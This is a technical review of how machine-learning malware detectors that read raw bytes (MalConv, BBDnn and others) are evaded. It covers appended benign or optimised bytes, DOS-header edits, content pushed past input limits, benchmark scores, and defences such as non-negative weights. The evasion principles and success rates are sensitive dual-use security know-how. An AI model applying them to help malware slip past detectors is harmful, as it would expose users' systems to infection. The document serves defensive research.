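Ponte and colleagues left transformers out of their benchmark because of the memory needed to train them. They also cited a time per file 571% above MalConv's, which matches Kurlandski's measurement for Mamba. The Hrrformer networks took 0.26 and 0.36 seconds per file, about four to five times as long as the gated MalConv's 0.068 seconds.

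Eljamal and Hendawi's MalwareFormer (2026) uses a different method to reduce the computation needed for attention. It shortens the sequence inside the network and also lets each position attend only to others within a limited window. The table gives its results at four input limits.

| Input limit (bytes) | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 98.13% | 0.9917 |
| 100,000 | 98.45% | 0.9921 |
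| 150,000 | 98.35% | 0.9945 |
| 200,000 | 98.48% | 0.9942 |

Quadrupling the input length raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, which is about 106 more of the 30,233 test files classified correctly. Some of that gain may be noise, because Eljamal and Hendawi report two accuracies for 50,000 bytes that differ by 0.22 points.

Eljamal and Hendawi found that MalwareFormer wrongly flagged 1.94% of benign files, compared with 2.46% for AvastConv and 3.56% for MalConv. It missed 1.42% of malware, compared with 1.69% for AvastConv and 4.84% for MalConv. They attribute MalwareFormer's lead to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of a file. This explanation is doubtful because AvastConv did nearly as well and had a slightly higher AUC, 0.9968 against MalwareFormer's 0.9961.

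Eljamal and Hendawi don't report training time, memory use or time per file, so readers can't weigh MalwareFormer's extra accuracy against the time and memory it needs. Even the 200,000-byte version reads less than a tenth of each of their largest files, which exceed two million bytes.

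## Why can added bytes change the verdict?

MalConv can classify a malicious program as benign after someone adds bytes to it, even though every original byte is still there. In the toy file with four windows, the malware filter peaked at 0.9 and the benign filter at 0.3, which gave a score of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67. Suppose the file gains a fifth window, on which the benign filter responds at 0.8.

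| Filter | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Added window 5 | Old peak | New peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware filter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Benign filter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The score becomes 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the probability falls to σ(−0.3) = 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The malware filter responds to window 2 as strongly as before, but the benign filter's higher peak brings the score below zero.

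Max pooling is one cause, because a single window can replace a filter's peak, whereas it would barely change an average over 4,000 windows. The network also keeps no record of position, so the 128 peaks don't show whether one came from bytes after the last section, which Windows ignores. The small number of filters also matters, because a few windows can supply many of the peaks. Adding 10,000 bytes fills only 20 windows of 500 bytes, or 0.5% of a full-length input, but those windows could in principle supply every peak. Suciu and colleagues blamed this combination for MalConv's weakness.

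Max pooling also limits what added content can do, because extra windows can only raise peaks. In the toy file, a fifth window changes nothing if the benign filter's response to it is 0.3 or less. A response between 0.3 and 0.65 lowers the probability but doesn't change the verdict, and a response above 0.65 makes the file pass as benign. In a real network, the added content has to outweigh all the malicious evidence already in the file.

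Overwriting existing bytes can also remove evidence. Suppose window 2 contains inactive bytes, and changing them cuts the malware filter's response there from 0.9 to 0.1. The filter's highest response is then 0.2, in window 4. The score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7 and the probability 0.33, without any new benign evidence.

### Optimised bytes

In 2018, two groups tested this weakness with full access to a trained MalConv, including its gradient. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji and colleagues altered 200 malicious files and reported an average evasion rate of 60% over three random splits of the data. The 10,000 optimised bytes they added to each file made up only 1% of the input. In one file they examined, these bytes repeated a small set of values, while random bytes covered the whole range.

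The 60% may include files the network would have missed anyway. The group's networks missed about 15% of malicious files before any change, and the paper doesn't state that the network had detected all 200 files. If it had already missed 15% of them, the evasion rate among previously detected files would be about 53%.

In *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples* (2018), Kreuk, Barak and colleagues reported a much higher evasion rate with far fewer bytes. They trained MalConv on about 14,400 files, then added 500 to 999 bytes to each malicious file, enough to fill at least one complete filter window. About 99% of the files evaded the network. Evasion rates stayed between 98.0% and 99.2% when the maximum was raised to 2,500 bytes, so one well-chosen window was apparently enough, as in the toy file.

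The group also plotted the convolutional layer's average response along one file. After the change, the highest response came from the added content, which the group called a "distraction" from the malicious part. In a test on 223 malicious files from five families, they moved the added content from the end of each file to the middle, and every file still passed as benign. The content stayed aligned with the filter windows, so the filters read the same 500 bytes as before, and the move did not affect max pooling. When the group put content made for one file into another, 75% of the files still evaded the network. The other 25% may have contained malicious evidence too strong for that content to outweigh.

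The training data make the 99% hard to interpret. The malicious training files came from a Microsoft collection that lacks PE headers, while the benign ones were programs from a Windows 8.1 installation and more than 50 software vendors. The network could therefore have learned to treat a header as a sign that a file was benign, and its 97% accuracy on similar test files would not have revealed this. The group altered complete malicious files from VirusShare, and did not report how many the network detected before any change. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it says little about how easily a well-trained detector fails.

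The three MalConv models that Suciu and colleagues compared show the effect of training data more directly. They appended random bytes, bytes copied from the beginnings of benign programs, and bytes optimised with a single gradient calculation. The table gives the evasion rates.

| Added content | Bytes added | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
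| Random | 500 to 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from benign programs | 500 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from benign programs | 10,000 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Optimised | 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| Optimised | 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| Optimised | 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| Optimised | 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Optimised content worked best against the model with the most training data. Suciu's group suggests that a network trained on more data learns more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient calculation is a better guide for choosing all the added bytes. The 1% success rate against the model with the least training data doesn't show that it is robust, because the group expected that recalculating the gradient after each change would raise the rate. Kreuk's group did recalculate it and reached 99% against a model trained on a similarly small set.

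Copied content showed the opposite pattern and worked best on the smallest model. The group took this as a sign of overfitting, because a network that has memorised byte sequences from benign files will respond strongly when they reappear.

The amount of added content also mattered more than in Kreuk's experiment. Against the model trained on 12.5 million files, one window of optimised bytes evaded detection in 13% of cases, and 20 windows did so in 71%. A better-trained network probably detects more malicious evidence in each file, so more added content is needed to outweigh it.

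Suciu's group also tested changes to the filler between sections, which averaged about 2,000 bytes per file. Against the EMBER model, changing 291 filler bytes gave an evasion rate of 15%, while appending content to the end of the file took about 500 bytes to reach the same rate. Against the model trained on 12.5 million files, changing about 1,000 filler bytes gave 27%, while appending the same number gave around 20%. Filler often shares a filter window with real content, so a few changes there can alter how the filters respond to that content. But files contain limited filler, and the evasion rate never exceeded 28%.

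### Where the evidence lies

Kolosnjaji's group found that the network's gradient was on average much larger for the first bytes of a file than for later ones. They attributed this to differences in file length, which make later positions more likely to hold only padding. They expected changing bytes near the start to be more effective than adding bytes at the end, but harder to do without breaking the program.

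In 200 malicious files that Suciu's group examined, the first 1,000 windows, or half a megabyte, supplied 79% of the peaks but made up only 24% of the input. Much of this also reflects file length, because 55% of the files were smaller than half a megabyte. If all the peaks in those smaller files came from the first 1,000 windows, the larger files must have had about 53% of their peaks there. A one-megabyte file would have half of its peaks there even if its evidence were spread evenly. The 79% figure therefore reflects the sizes of malicious files more than the importance of their beginnings.

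*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* provides more specific evidence. For that 2019 study, Demetrio's group used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It compares the file with a baseline, in this case an input made only of padding:

attribution of number i = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average slope for number i between x′ and x

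Here x is the file's embedding values and x′ is the baseline's. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for x and x′. Most points between x′ and x don't correspond to any real file, so the method describes the network's arithmetic better than its behaviour on actual programs.

EMBER's MalConv gave more weight to the main fields of the PE header than to any section, although the code section also received a large share. It gave some weight to the DOS header, nearly all of which Windows ignores. Demetrio's group then changed only the 58 unused bytes in the DOS headers of 60 malicious files, and 52 of the files (87%) evaded the network. With so few files, sampling error alone means the true evasion rate could be roughly 76% to 93%.

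These 58 bytes lie in the first filter window, together with much of the PE header. In Raff's 2017 activation maps, about 60% of the marked regions were in the header, so many of MalConv's strongest filter responses probably come from the first window or two. Changing the 58 bytes alters every filter's response to the first window, which can weaken malicious evidence and create benign evidence. Demetrio's group noted that the change would not fool a human analyst, who could easily replace the altered header with a standard one.

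Canale (2026) got a very different result in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, after training MalConv on 184,103 Windows programs and altering 1,000 malicious files that it detected. The change to the DOS header let one file (0.1%) evade detection. An attribution method related to integrated gradients assigned 86% of the weight to the body of the file and only 0.8% to the DOS header. Yet the first four kilobytes alone separated malicious from benign files as well as the whole file did. Several parts of each file apparently contained enough evidence for this network to classify it, so altering one small part rarely changed the verdict.

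Where in a file the evidence lies therefore depends on the training files as well as the network's design. Canale's collection was unusually easy to separate into malware and benign files, and even a count of byte values reached an AUC of 0.990. Its benign files came from a limited range of toolchains (the software used to build programs). The network was hard to evade but unreliable on unfamiliar software, wrongly flagging 29.9% of benign files from a toolchain absent from its training data.

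The same network was also less vulnerable to appended bytes. Kolosnjaji-style optimised bytes evaded it in 2.6% of cases with one kilobyte and 16.8% with ten. Random bytes never worked, even with 100 kilobytes, and bytes from benign programs worked in at most 1% of cases.

### Content copied from benign programs

Copied content did much better in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, also by Demetrio's group. The group used only the detector's output, not its weights or gradient, to select constant data from benign programs, then added the data to 500 malicious files, at the end or as new sections. The targets were EMBER's MalConv and the trees trained on EMBER features. Before any change, MalConv detected 69% of the group's wider collection of 15,000 malicious files and the trees detected 95%, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 3.9%.

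| Where the content went | MalConv: average amount added | MalConv: detection rate | Trees: average amount added | Trees: detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of file | 298 KB | 63% | 302 KB | 52% |
| End of file | 511 KB | 6% | 413 KB | 33% |
| End of file | 927 KB | 6% | 941 KB | 28% |
| New sections | 359 KB | 39% | 356 KB | 57% |
| New sections | 487 KB | 10% | 643 KB | 22% |
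| New sections | 935 KB | 4% | 1,227 KB | 14% |

Adding half a megabyte or more to the files lowered MalConv's detection rate to about 5%, whether the detector returned a score or only a verdict. Adding random bytes lowered it only slightly, so the type of content mattered as well as the amount.

This result seems to conflict with the 1–2% that Suciu's group measured for copied content on the two models with more training data. The difference in size could explain much of the gap. Ten thousand bytes fill 20 windows, while 511 kilobytes fill about 1,000, so each filter that favours a benign verdict has many more chances of a high response. Suciu's group also always used the beginnings of benign files, whereas Demetrio's group chose its content according to the detector's output. The drawback of this evasion is that the added content would be larger than the original program for more than half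 of the files in Suciu's sample of 200.

The trees were vulnerable too, so the problem is not confined to max pooling. Added content changes many of the features the trees use, such as the byte counts. Adding new sections lowered the trees' detection rate more than appending bytes to the end of the file did, except with the smallest amounts. The group attributes this to the extra section table entries, which affect more of the features.

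### Why the rates cannot be compared

The published rates for MalConv run from 0.1% to 99%, but they can't be used to rank methods or models. Ponte and colleagues point out that such studies use different data, training and test splits, and detection thresholds. Some train their own models, while others use pretrained ones. The number of altered files also ranges from dozens to thousands.

The threshold alone can change a result considerably. Most of the studies that state a threshold use 0.5. *Adversarial EXEmples*, a later comparison by Demetrio, Coull and others, sets each model's threshold to give a 0.1% false positive rate, which means a threshold of 0.99 for EMBER's MalConv. A file whose score falls from 0.995 to 0.98 evades the detector at that threshold but would still count as malware at 0.5.

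The reported evasion rate also depends on which files a study tests. Suciu's group used only detected files that left room to add content within the input limit. In their separate sample of 200 malicious files, 13% were longer than MalConv's limit of about two million bytes, so adding bytes at the end of those files could not have affected the verdict. Including such files would lower the reported evasion rate for the same network.

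A low evasion rate can also mean that the search for suitable bytes failed. Max pooling gives a zero gradient to every window that supplies no peak, so the gradient may be no help in choosing the new bytes. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, the gradient was mostly zero for content inserted before a program's first section, and MalConv's detection rate barely fell. A search that used only the network's score did lower the rate with the same kind of insertion, so the network was vulnerable even though the gradient-based attack had little effect. A failed search may also explain why Suciu could not reproduce Kolosnjaji's 60%.

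### Fooling one model but not another

Content that fools one network often fails against another, even when both have the same design. Suciu and colleagues took altered files that had evaded the EMBER model and tested them on the model trained on 12.5 million files, then did the reverse. They counted only files whose original version the second model detected. At most two of 400 files evaded the second model in each set of tests. This surprised them because images altered with a similar single-step calculation often fool other image classifiers.

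They left the reason for future work, but it may lie in how the networks learn. Each network learns its own embedding table and filters, and optimised bytes produce high responses in the filters of one network. In another network's filters, the same bytes may have almost the same effect as random bytes, which never evaded any of Suciu's models. The two training sets also differed greatly in size, and the EMBER model read only half as much of each file.

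Kreuk's 75% result is consistent with this because the experiment moved content between files but kept the same network, including the filters that had responded to that content.

Changes near the start of a file carried over better between networks in *Adversarial EXEmples*, which tested 104 malicious files on MalConv, several versions of a five-layer network and the trees. Content inserted into the header or just after it generally lowered the detection rates of all the byte-level networks, even when the researchers had optimised it for a different one. They suggest that the networks had learned to rely on certain patterns, such as section names, being in certain places. An insertion moves these patterns whatever bytes it contains, so its effect depends less on one network's filters. Networks with the same design and training data also responded similarly to transferred files, which suggests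 that they had learned similar weaknesses.

None of the transferred changes affected the trees. Only a small part of their features comes directly from byte values, and the changes were small compared with the whole file. The trees were vulnerable only to content chosen to evade them, as in the tests with benign programs.

Files altered to fool the trees also evaded some commercial products. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio's group submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal, which ran about 70 antivirus products. On average, 46.6 products detected the original files and 34.5 detected the altered ones. Adding 50 kilobytes of random bytes instead reduced the number to 40.8, so nearly half of the decline may have come simply from changing the file, which can be enough to defeat an exact signature.

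Products varied widely around these averages. One detected 93.5% of the original files, 85.5% of those with random bytes added and 30.5% of those with the selected benign content. Another detected 85% of the original files, 46% with random bytes and 43.5% with the benign content, so the choice of content hardly mattered for that product. The group suggests that some products use a machine-learning model similar to the trees as a first check, which would explain the first product's results but not the second's.

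## Does a shorter input limit make a detector harder to fool?

Bytes beyond the input limit can't influence the verdict, so adding content there has no effect. But the network also doesn't process any malicious content there, so it may miss the malware.

When the toy file with four windows gained a fifth with a strong benign response, its probability of being malware fell from 0.67 to 0.43. A network that reads only four windows would ignore the fifth and still flag the file.

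If the added window is filler, to which neither filter responds, and the malicious window comes last, the four-window network's malware peak is only 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the probability drops to 0.33.

| Windows the network reads | Benign window added at the end | Malicious window comes last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 0.67 (malware) | 0.33 (benign) |
| Five | 0.43 (benign) | 0.67 (malware) |

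### Malicious content beyond the limit

In 2017, Raff and colleagues argued that malware could trivially get past an earlier detector, which cut every file to 256 kilobytes, by being large enough and carrying its malicious part at the end. MalConv's limit of two million bytes has the same weakness. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues called this a serious limitation in 2021, partly because it undermines defences against added content. A network that has learned to disregard such content still fails if it never reads the malicious part. *Transformers for End-to-End InfoSec Tasks* (2022) reports the same problem for a transformer that reads only the first 4,096 bytes of each file.

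A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), gives the strictest version of the argument. If truncation removes the malicious code from a file, what remains is identical to the benign program without that code, so a detector can't distinguish the two. This holds only if the bytes the network reads are exactly the same in both files. Windows loads a section only if the section table near the start of the file lists it, so malicious content in a new section would usually leave some trace within the limit. Whether that trace is enough for detection depends on the network.

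Truncation is common even among unaltered files. In the sample from Suciu and colleagues, 45% of the malicious files were at least half a megabyte, so a 100-kilobyte limit would cut off most of their content. The loss matters most when someone has inserted malware into a legitimate program, because only a small part of the file is malicious and that part can be anywhere.

A limit also gives no protection against content inserted near the start, and a short one may make the detector easier to fool. There, 4,096 bytes inserted before the first section take up 4% of a 100-kilobyte input but only 0.2% of MalConv's. If the file already fills the input, the insertion also pushes 4,096 original bytes past the limit.

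### How EXE-Bench compares detectors

The most extensive comparison of networks with different limits is EXE-Bench, the 2026 benchmark by Ponte and colleagues. Its 30 models are the trees trained on EMBER features, five end-to-end networks, and 24 variants of four of those networks, each variant with guarantees against small changes. Ponte and colleagues recovered 749,986 labelled files from EMBER 2017 and split them at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They trained every model on the same files. Each model's overall score is the average of four scores between 0 and 1.

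The accuracy score is the F1 on the test files. The stability score is the average F1 on newer files from another collection, Speakeasy, dated January 2019 to April 2022. Ponte and colleagues divided these 43,504 files into ten four-month periods and weighted each period's F1 by its number of files. The last period holds 43% of the files, so it influences the stability score most.

The speed score is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file on an ordinary processor. MalConv's 0.98 corresponds to about 0.02 seconds, and the trees' 0.87 to about 0.14 seconds, including feature extraction.

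For the robustness score, Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 malicious programs from the EMBER test set. They chose unpacked programs to avoid corrupting files. Every method used only the detector's answers, not its weights or gradient, and made one of three kinds of change:

- overwriting the DOS header, except for the two fields that Windows needs
- inserting up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section
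- adding up to 50 new sections of data copied from benign programs, which can amount to megabytes

They also tested every file altered to fool one model on all the others. They tested the 24 variants only on these transferred files, because attacking the variants directly would have taken too much computation.

Ponte and colleagues then plot each model's detection rate against a budget ε, the largest edit distance allowed between the original and the altered file. The robustness score is the area under this curve, divided by the largest edit distance in the whole benchmark so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

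R = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Suppose the largest distance is 4 megabytes, and a detector catches 90% of the altered files at budgets up to 1 megabyte and 50% at larger ones. Its robustness score is the average detection rate over all budgets, (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.6, not the rate against any particular attack. Budgets up to 4,096 bytes cover only about 0.1% of the range in this example, so the score depends almost entirely on the detection rate at budgets of hundreds of kilobytes or more.

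The published formula for DR(ε) counts the altered files that are within the budget and still detected, but divides by the number of all altered files. Taken literally, DR(ε) could never fall as the budget grows, even though one would expect a stronger attacker to lower it. Dividing by only the files within the budget would make more sense, and the benchmark's code may do so.

### The scores

| Model | Input limit (bytes) | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
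| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trees on EMBER features | None | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 102,400 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 2,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 512,000 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| AvastConv | 512,000 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The sixth model without guarantees, the image network ResNet18, scored 0.61 overall.

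MalConv's F1 falls from 0.99 on the test files to 0.52 on the newer ones, which shows how misleading accuracy on familiar files can be. Its robustness is only 0.18. Ponte and colleagues think it probably overfits the data available when it was trained. The random split may also inflate every model's test score, because the test files come from the same period as the training files, unlike those in EMBER's original split. The newer files come from a different collection, so the fall to 0.52 doesn't measure ageing alone. The best models' F1 fluctuated from one period to the next instead of declining steadily.

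BBDnn loses little accuracy by reading only 100 kilobytes. At a 1% false positive rate, its F1 of 0.97 implies that it detects about 95% of the malicious test files, compared with about 99% for MalConv. However, BBDnn ranks second overall because of its robustness score, without which it would tie with NGramConv at an average of 0.87.

The trees match BBDnn's robustness without any input limit, so a high score doesn't require a short input. Their features also seem to help when all models get the same short input. *Transformers for End-to-End InfoSec Tasks* gave every model the same 4,096 bytes, and trees on hand-made features beat both MalConv and the transformer.

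### Is BBDnn's short input the reason?

Ponte and colleagues suggest that a shorter input limit may make a detector harder to fool. BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. New sections can lie beyond that point, where copying more benign content into them doesn't help the attacker. Adding sections still changes the section table, which is within BBDnn's input, by 40 bytes per section, or 2,000 bytes for 50 sections.

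The input limit alone doesn't explain the robustness scores. If a 300,000-byte program gains a megabyte of benign sections at its end, BBDnn reads none of the added content and MalConv reads all of it. NGramConv and AvastConv, which have a 512-kilobyte limit, read about a fifth of it. If only the limit mattered, they would score between BBDnn and MalConv, but both score below MalConv.

A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. A limit blocks content added to the end of a file only if the file already fills the input. The 300,000-byte program leaves room for 212,000 more bytes under a 512-kilobyte limit, and a small fraction of that has been enough to fool MalConv. A 512-kilobyte limit may therefore be too long to protect most files, while a 100-kilobyte limit protects many more.

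Even so, a 512-kilobyte limit should protect the larger files. If the 5,000 programs resembled Suciu's sample, the limit would exclude most of the added sections for about 45% of them. NGramConv's 0.06 is far too low for that, so NGramConv probably also fails on changes near the start of the file, which every network reads. If BBDnn resists those changes better, its input limit can't be the reason.

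AvastConv is a weaker test because it performed poorly even on unaltered files. Its F1 of 0.78 implies that it detects only about 64% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Its poor accuracy can't fully explain its robustness of 0.01, because the far more accurate version trained on files with randomly deleted bytes still had a robustness of only 0.04.

BBDnn also differs from the others in design. Neither its depth nor its average pooling is enough by itself to explain its results, since AvastConv has four layers and average pooling. The design as a whole seems to matter, because variants that split a file into chunks and take a vote scored 0.45–0.58 when built on BBDnn and 0.11–0.19 on the other three networks.

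### Earlier tests of a 100-kilobyte network

The five-layer networks in *Adversarial EXEmples* share BBDnn's general design and read 100 kilobytes, while the study's MalConv reads about one megabyte. When the researchers used full access to the networks' weights to choose their changes, the results depended on where in the file they made them.

| Content changed | Amount (bytes) | 100-kilobyte networks | MalConv |
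| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First part of the DOS header | 58 | Little effect | Lower detection |
| Whole DOS header | 118–290 | Substantially lower detection | Lower detection |
| Extended DOS header | 630–4,386 | Much lower detection | Much lower detection |
| Insertion before the first section | 1,024–4,096 | Much lower detection | Little effect |
| Appended content | About 10,000 | Little effect | Lower detection |

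The short input explains the last row, because the network never reads bytes appended to a file longer than 100 kilobytes. Appending benign content with a method that used only the detector's output also failed against these networks, although it worked against MalConv and the trees. But they were vulnerable to an average of about three kilobytes of changes near the start of the file.

Demetrio, Coull and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. MalConv's filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears, while BBDnn's stacked layers combine neighbouring responses, so both the position and the strength of added content matter. Coull and Gardner found signs of this sensitivity to position in their own 100-kilobyte network. It appeared to recognise programs built with Microsoft's tools by the location of a string after the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker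 adds near the start of a file. This clue helps with ordinary files but may fail when an insertion moves the string.

Coull and Gardner also found influential features throughout the 100 kilobytes, whereas Demetrio's group had found most of MalConv's in the header. Spreading the evidence could make it harder for a small change to reverse the verdict. Training affected this spread, however. In the version trained with dropout, most of the evidence that the WannaCry worm was malicious came from a few segments, while in the version trained on the smallest dataset it came from throughout the input.

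Training data also affected robustness at a fixed input limit. *Adversarial EXEmples* tested 100-kilobyte networks trained on EMBER and others trained on a larger private collection of 16.3 million files. The networks trained on the larger collection were less robust under nearly every attack that used the networks' weights, but more robust when attacks used only their output. On unaltered malware in the EMBER test set, the EMBER-trained networks detected 93–95% of files and the others 49–50%. Training data had an even larger effect on Suciu's MalConv models.

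These findings seem to conflict with BBDnn's robustness of 0.79, because EXE-Bench also overwrote the DOS header and inserted content before the first section. Several differences could explain the gap. EXE-Bench's methods did not use gradients, and its threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate instead of 0.1%. It also included files altered to fool other models, which are often easier to detect, and it tested about 50 times as many malicious files.

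### Limits of the benchmark

The most important gap in EXE-Bench is that it measures only one of the input limit's two effects. None of its three kinds of change deliberately places a program's malicious part beyond a network's input, so BBDnn's score benefits from ignoring added content but loses almost nothing from missing malicious content. Its score of 0.79 is evidence that it resists the tested changes, but not that it resists an attacker who exploits the short input.

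Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that a small input can give a model an advantage by cutting off the injected content. They left out methods that rewrite a program's code because these require commercial tools, and they left out another method because it is known to corrupt files. A model that did well in the benchmark might do worse against the omitted methods. Some of the tested changes were also weak. One tested method copies a certain kind of section from benign programs, but some of those programs lacked it, so some altered files gained only empty sections and were still kept as valid changes.

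The robustness test also excluded packed programs, which are common among malware. Training used only files from 2017 or earlier, and the dates in the stability test come from timestamps that malware authors can falsify. Ponte and colleagues report one score per model without a range across training runs, so it's unclear how much of a difference like 0.06 versus 0.18 is due to chance.

### The experiment that is missing

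No published study appears to have varied only the input limit and measured robustness. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* tested a longer input with MalConv, and Eljamal and Hendawi did so with their transformer. Both measured performance only on unaltered files, so their results don't show whether the longer input made the detector easier or harder to fool.

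A direct test would train BBDnn and MalConv on identical files at input limits of 100 kilobytes, 512 kilobytes and two megabytes, with several training runs of each model at each limit. It would then compare their detection rates on two sets of altered files, one with added benign content and one with the malicious part beyond the shortest limit. If BBDnn kept its lead at every limit, the architecture would be the better explanation for it. If MalConv became much more robust to added content at 100 kilobytes, the short input would be the better explanation, and the second set would show how much detection falls when the malicious part lies beyond the limit.

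## Can a network be trained to ignore added content?

Added content fools MalConv by supplying evidence that a file is benign, so one defence is a network that cannot use such evidence. Another is adversarial training, which adds altered files to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Researchers have tried both with networks that read raw bytes.

### Removing the evidence of innocence

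In 2018 Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv+, a version of MalConv in which no weight could be negative. After every training step, they reset negative weights to zero.

They explain the idea with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a file by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. If neither the features nor the weights can be negative, the rule becomes

malware if w(1) × x(1) + w(2) × x(2) + … ≥ |b|

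where b is the bias, which must be negative or the model would flag every file. A pattern typical of benign files ends up with a weight near zero. Such patterns help to set the threshold during training but play no part in later verdicts. The protection works in one direction only, which is enough here because nobody wants to make a benign program look malicious.

For MalConv, the argument runs as follows:

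1. The attacker only adds content, because removing or changing the malicious parts could break the program.
2. New windows can raise a filter's peak but never lower it.
3. The layers after pooling have no negative weights, so a higher peak raises the malware score or leaves it unchanged.
4. Absent content contributes nothing, so a file counts as benign until it shows enough malicious evidence.

If all four hold, a file that the network flags stays flagged whatever the attacker adds. For the toy file with four windows, changing the benign filter's weight from −2 to 0 gives a score of 2 × 0.9 − 0 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.3 and a malware probability of 0.79. Adding the fifth window raises the benign filter's peak from 0.3 to 0.8, but the score stays the same because the filter's weight is 0.

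| Toy network | Original file | With the added window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign filter's weight is −2 | 0.67 (malware) | 0.43 (benign) |
| Benign filter's weight is 0 | 0.79 (malware) | 0.79 (malware) |

The non-negative constraint fails if the last layer has separate "malicious" and "benign" outputs joined by softmax, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. In the toy network, a benign output of 2 × (benign peak) has a positive weight, but subtracting it from the malicious output gives the benign peak a weight of −2 again. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that a non-negative network with softmax has an equivalent unconstrained form, so the defence needs a single sigmoid output.

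### The price in missed malware

Fleshman's group trained on two million files and tested on 80,000. To test added content, they added a section to malicious files and optimised its bytes against the network, whose weights they knew. The unconstrained MalConv classified 95.4% of the altered files as benign, compared with 0.6% for the constrained MalConv+. MalConv caught the other 4.6% only because its output for them had rounded to exactly 1, which left the attack without a gradient to follow.

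The group ran a similar test on a model that uses six-byte n-grams. Adding the 41 most benign n-grams made every malicious file pass as benign. The non-negative version could not be fooled this way because none of its n-grams counted towards benign.

Both models lost accuracy on unaltered files.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | 94.1% | 0.913 | 97.2% | 0.981 |
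| MalConv+ | 89.4% | 0.908 | 88.8% | 0.953 |
| N-grams | 95.5% | 0.926 | 98.7% | 0.996 |
| N-grams, non-negative | 91.1% | 0.915 | 88.5% | 0.955 |

MalConv+ missed 11.2% of malware, four times MalConv's 2.8%, and hardly reduced false alarms. The precision and detection rates imply about 90 false alarms per 1,000 malicious test files for MalConv+ and 93 for MalConv. This small reduction weakens Fleshman and colleagues' argument that the higher miss rate suits security products, for which missing some malware is better than raising false alarms. MalConv+ also had a lower AUC, so changing the detection threshold would not recover all of the lost performance.

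The toy network shows how accuracy is lost. Suppose a benign program has peaks of 0.4 on the malware filter and 0.8 on the benign one. With the original weights, its probability of being malware is 0.21. Without the benign evidence, the probability rises to 0.57, which is a false alarm. Changing the bias from −0.5 to −1 lowers it to 0.45, but the network then misses a malicious file with a malware peak of 0.45 and no benign evidence, which the original network caught.

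Fleshman's group suggests running both networks and relying on MalConv+ only when an attack seems to be under way. They observed that its confidence dropped sharply on altered files, so a drop could signal when to switch.

### When adding content also changes content

A monotone network's score never falls when its input rises. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) object in *MAL2GCN* that MalConv can't be made monotone. Non-negative weights make ordinary layers monotone, but not the embedding layer, which looks up a row of numbers in a table for each byte value. The row for byte 201 may contain smaller numbers than the row for byte 200, so a higher byte value can lower the score even if every number in the table is non-negative.

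This objection is sound when an attacker overwrites bytes, such as the filler between sections. It is weaker when the attacker adds whole new windows, because these don't change the rows of the existing bytes. In that case the one-way property comes from max pooling, and the embedding layer doesn't affect it.

More seriously, adding content to a program usually also changes some existing windows. A new section alters the section table, and content inserted before a section can shift the bytes after it relative to the filter windows. Either change can weaken malicious evidence. If the malware filter's peak in the toy file falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the non-negative network's score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the file is classified as benign without any benign evidence.

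New bytes also replace padding, and Fleshman's group attributed the 0.6% to this loss.

An input limit also undermines the argument, because added bytes can lower a peak by pushing existing bytes past the limit. In *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, Raff and colleagues called the non-negative defence "only moderately effective" because of MalConv's limit, and argued that the defence works better without it.

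Average pooling removes the protection even without a limit on input length. The malware filter's mean response over the toy file's four windows is 0.3, and adding a fifth window with no response lowers it to 0.24. Non-negative weights alone would therefore not protect a network such as AvastConv, which uses average pooling.

### A test on recompiled programs

Kargarnovin and colleagues cite three studies in which altered files evaded the non-negative MalConv. They describe all three as appending attacks, but at least one, by Lucas, Sharif and colleagues in 2021, modified the program's executable bytes, a change the defence was not designed to withstand.

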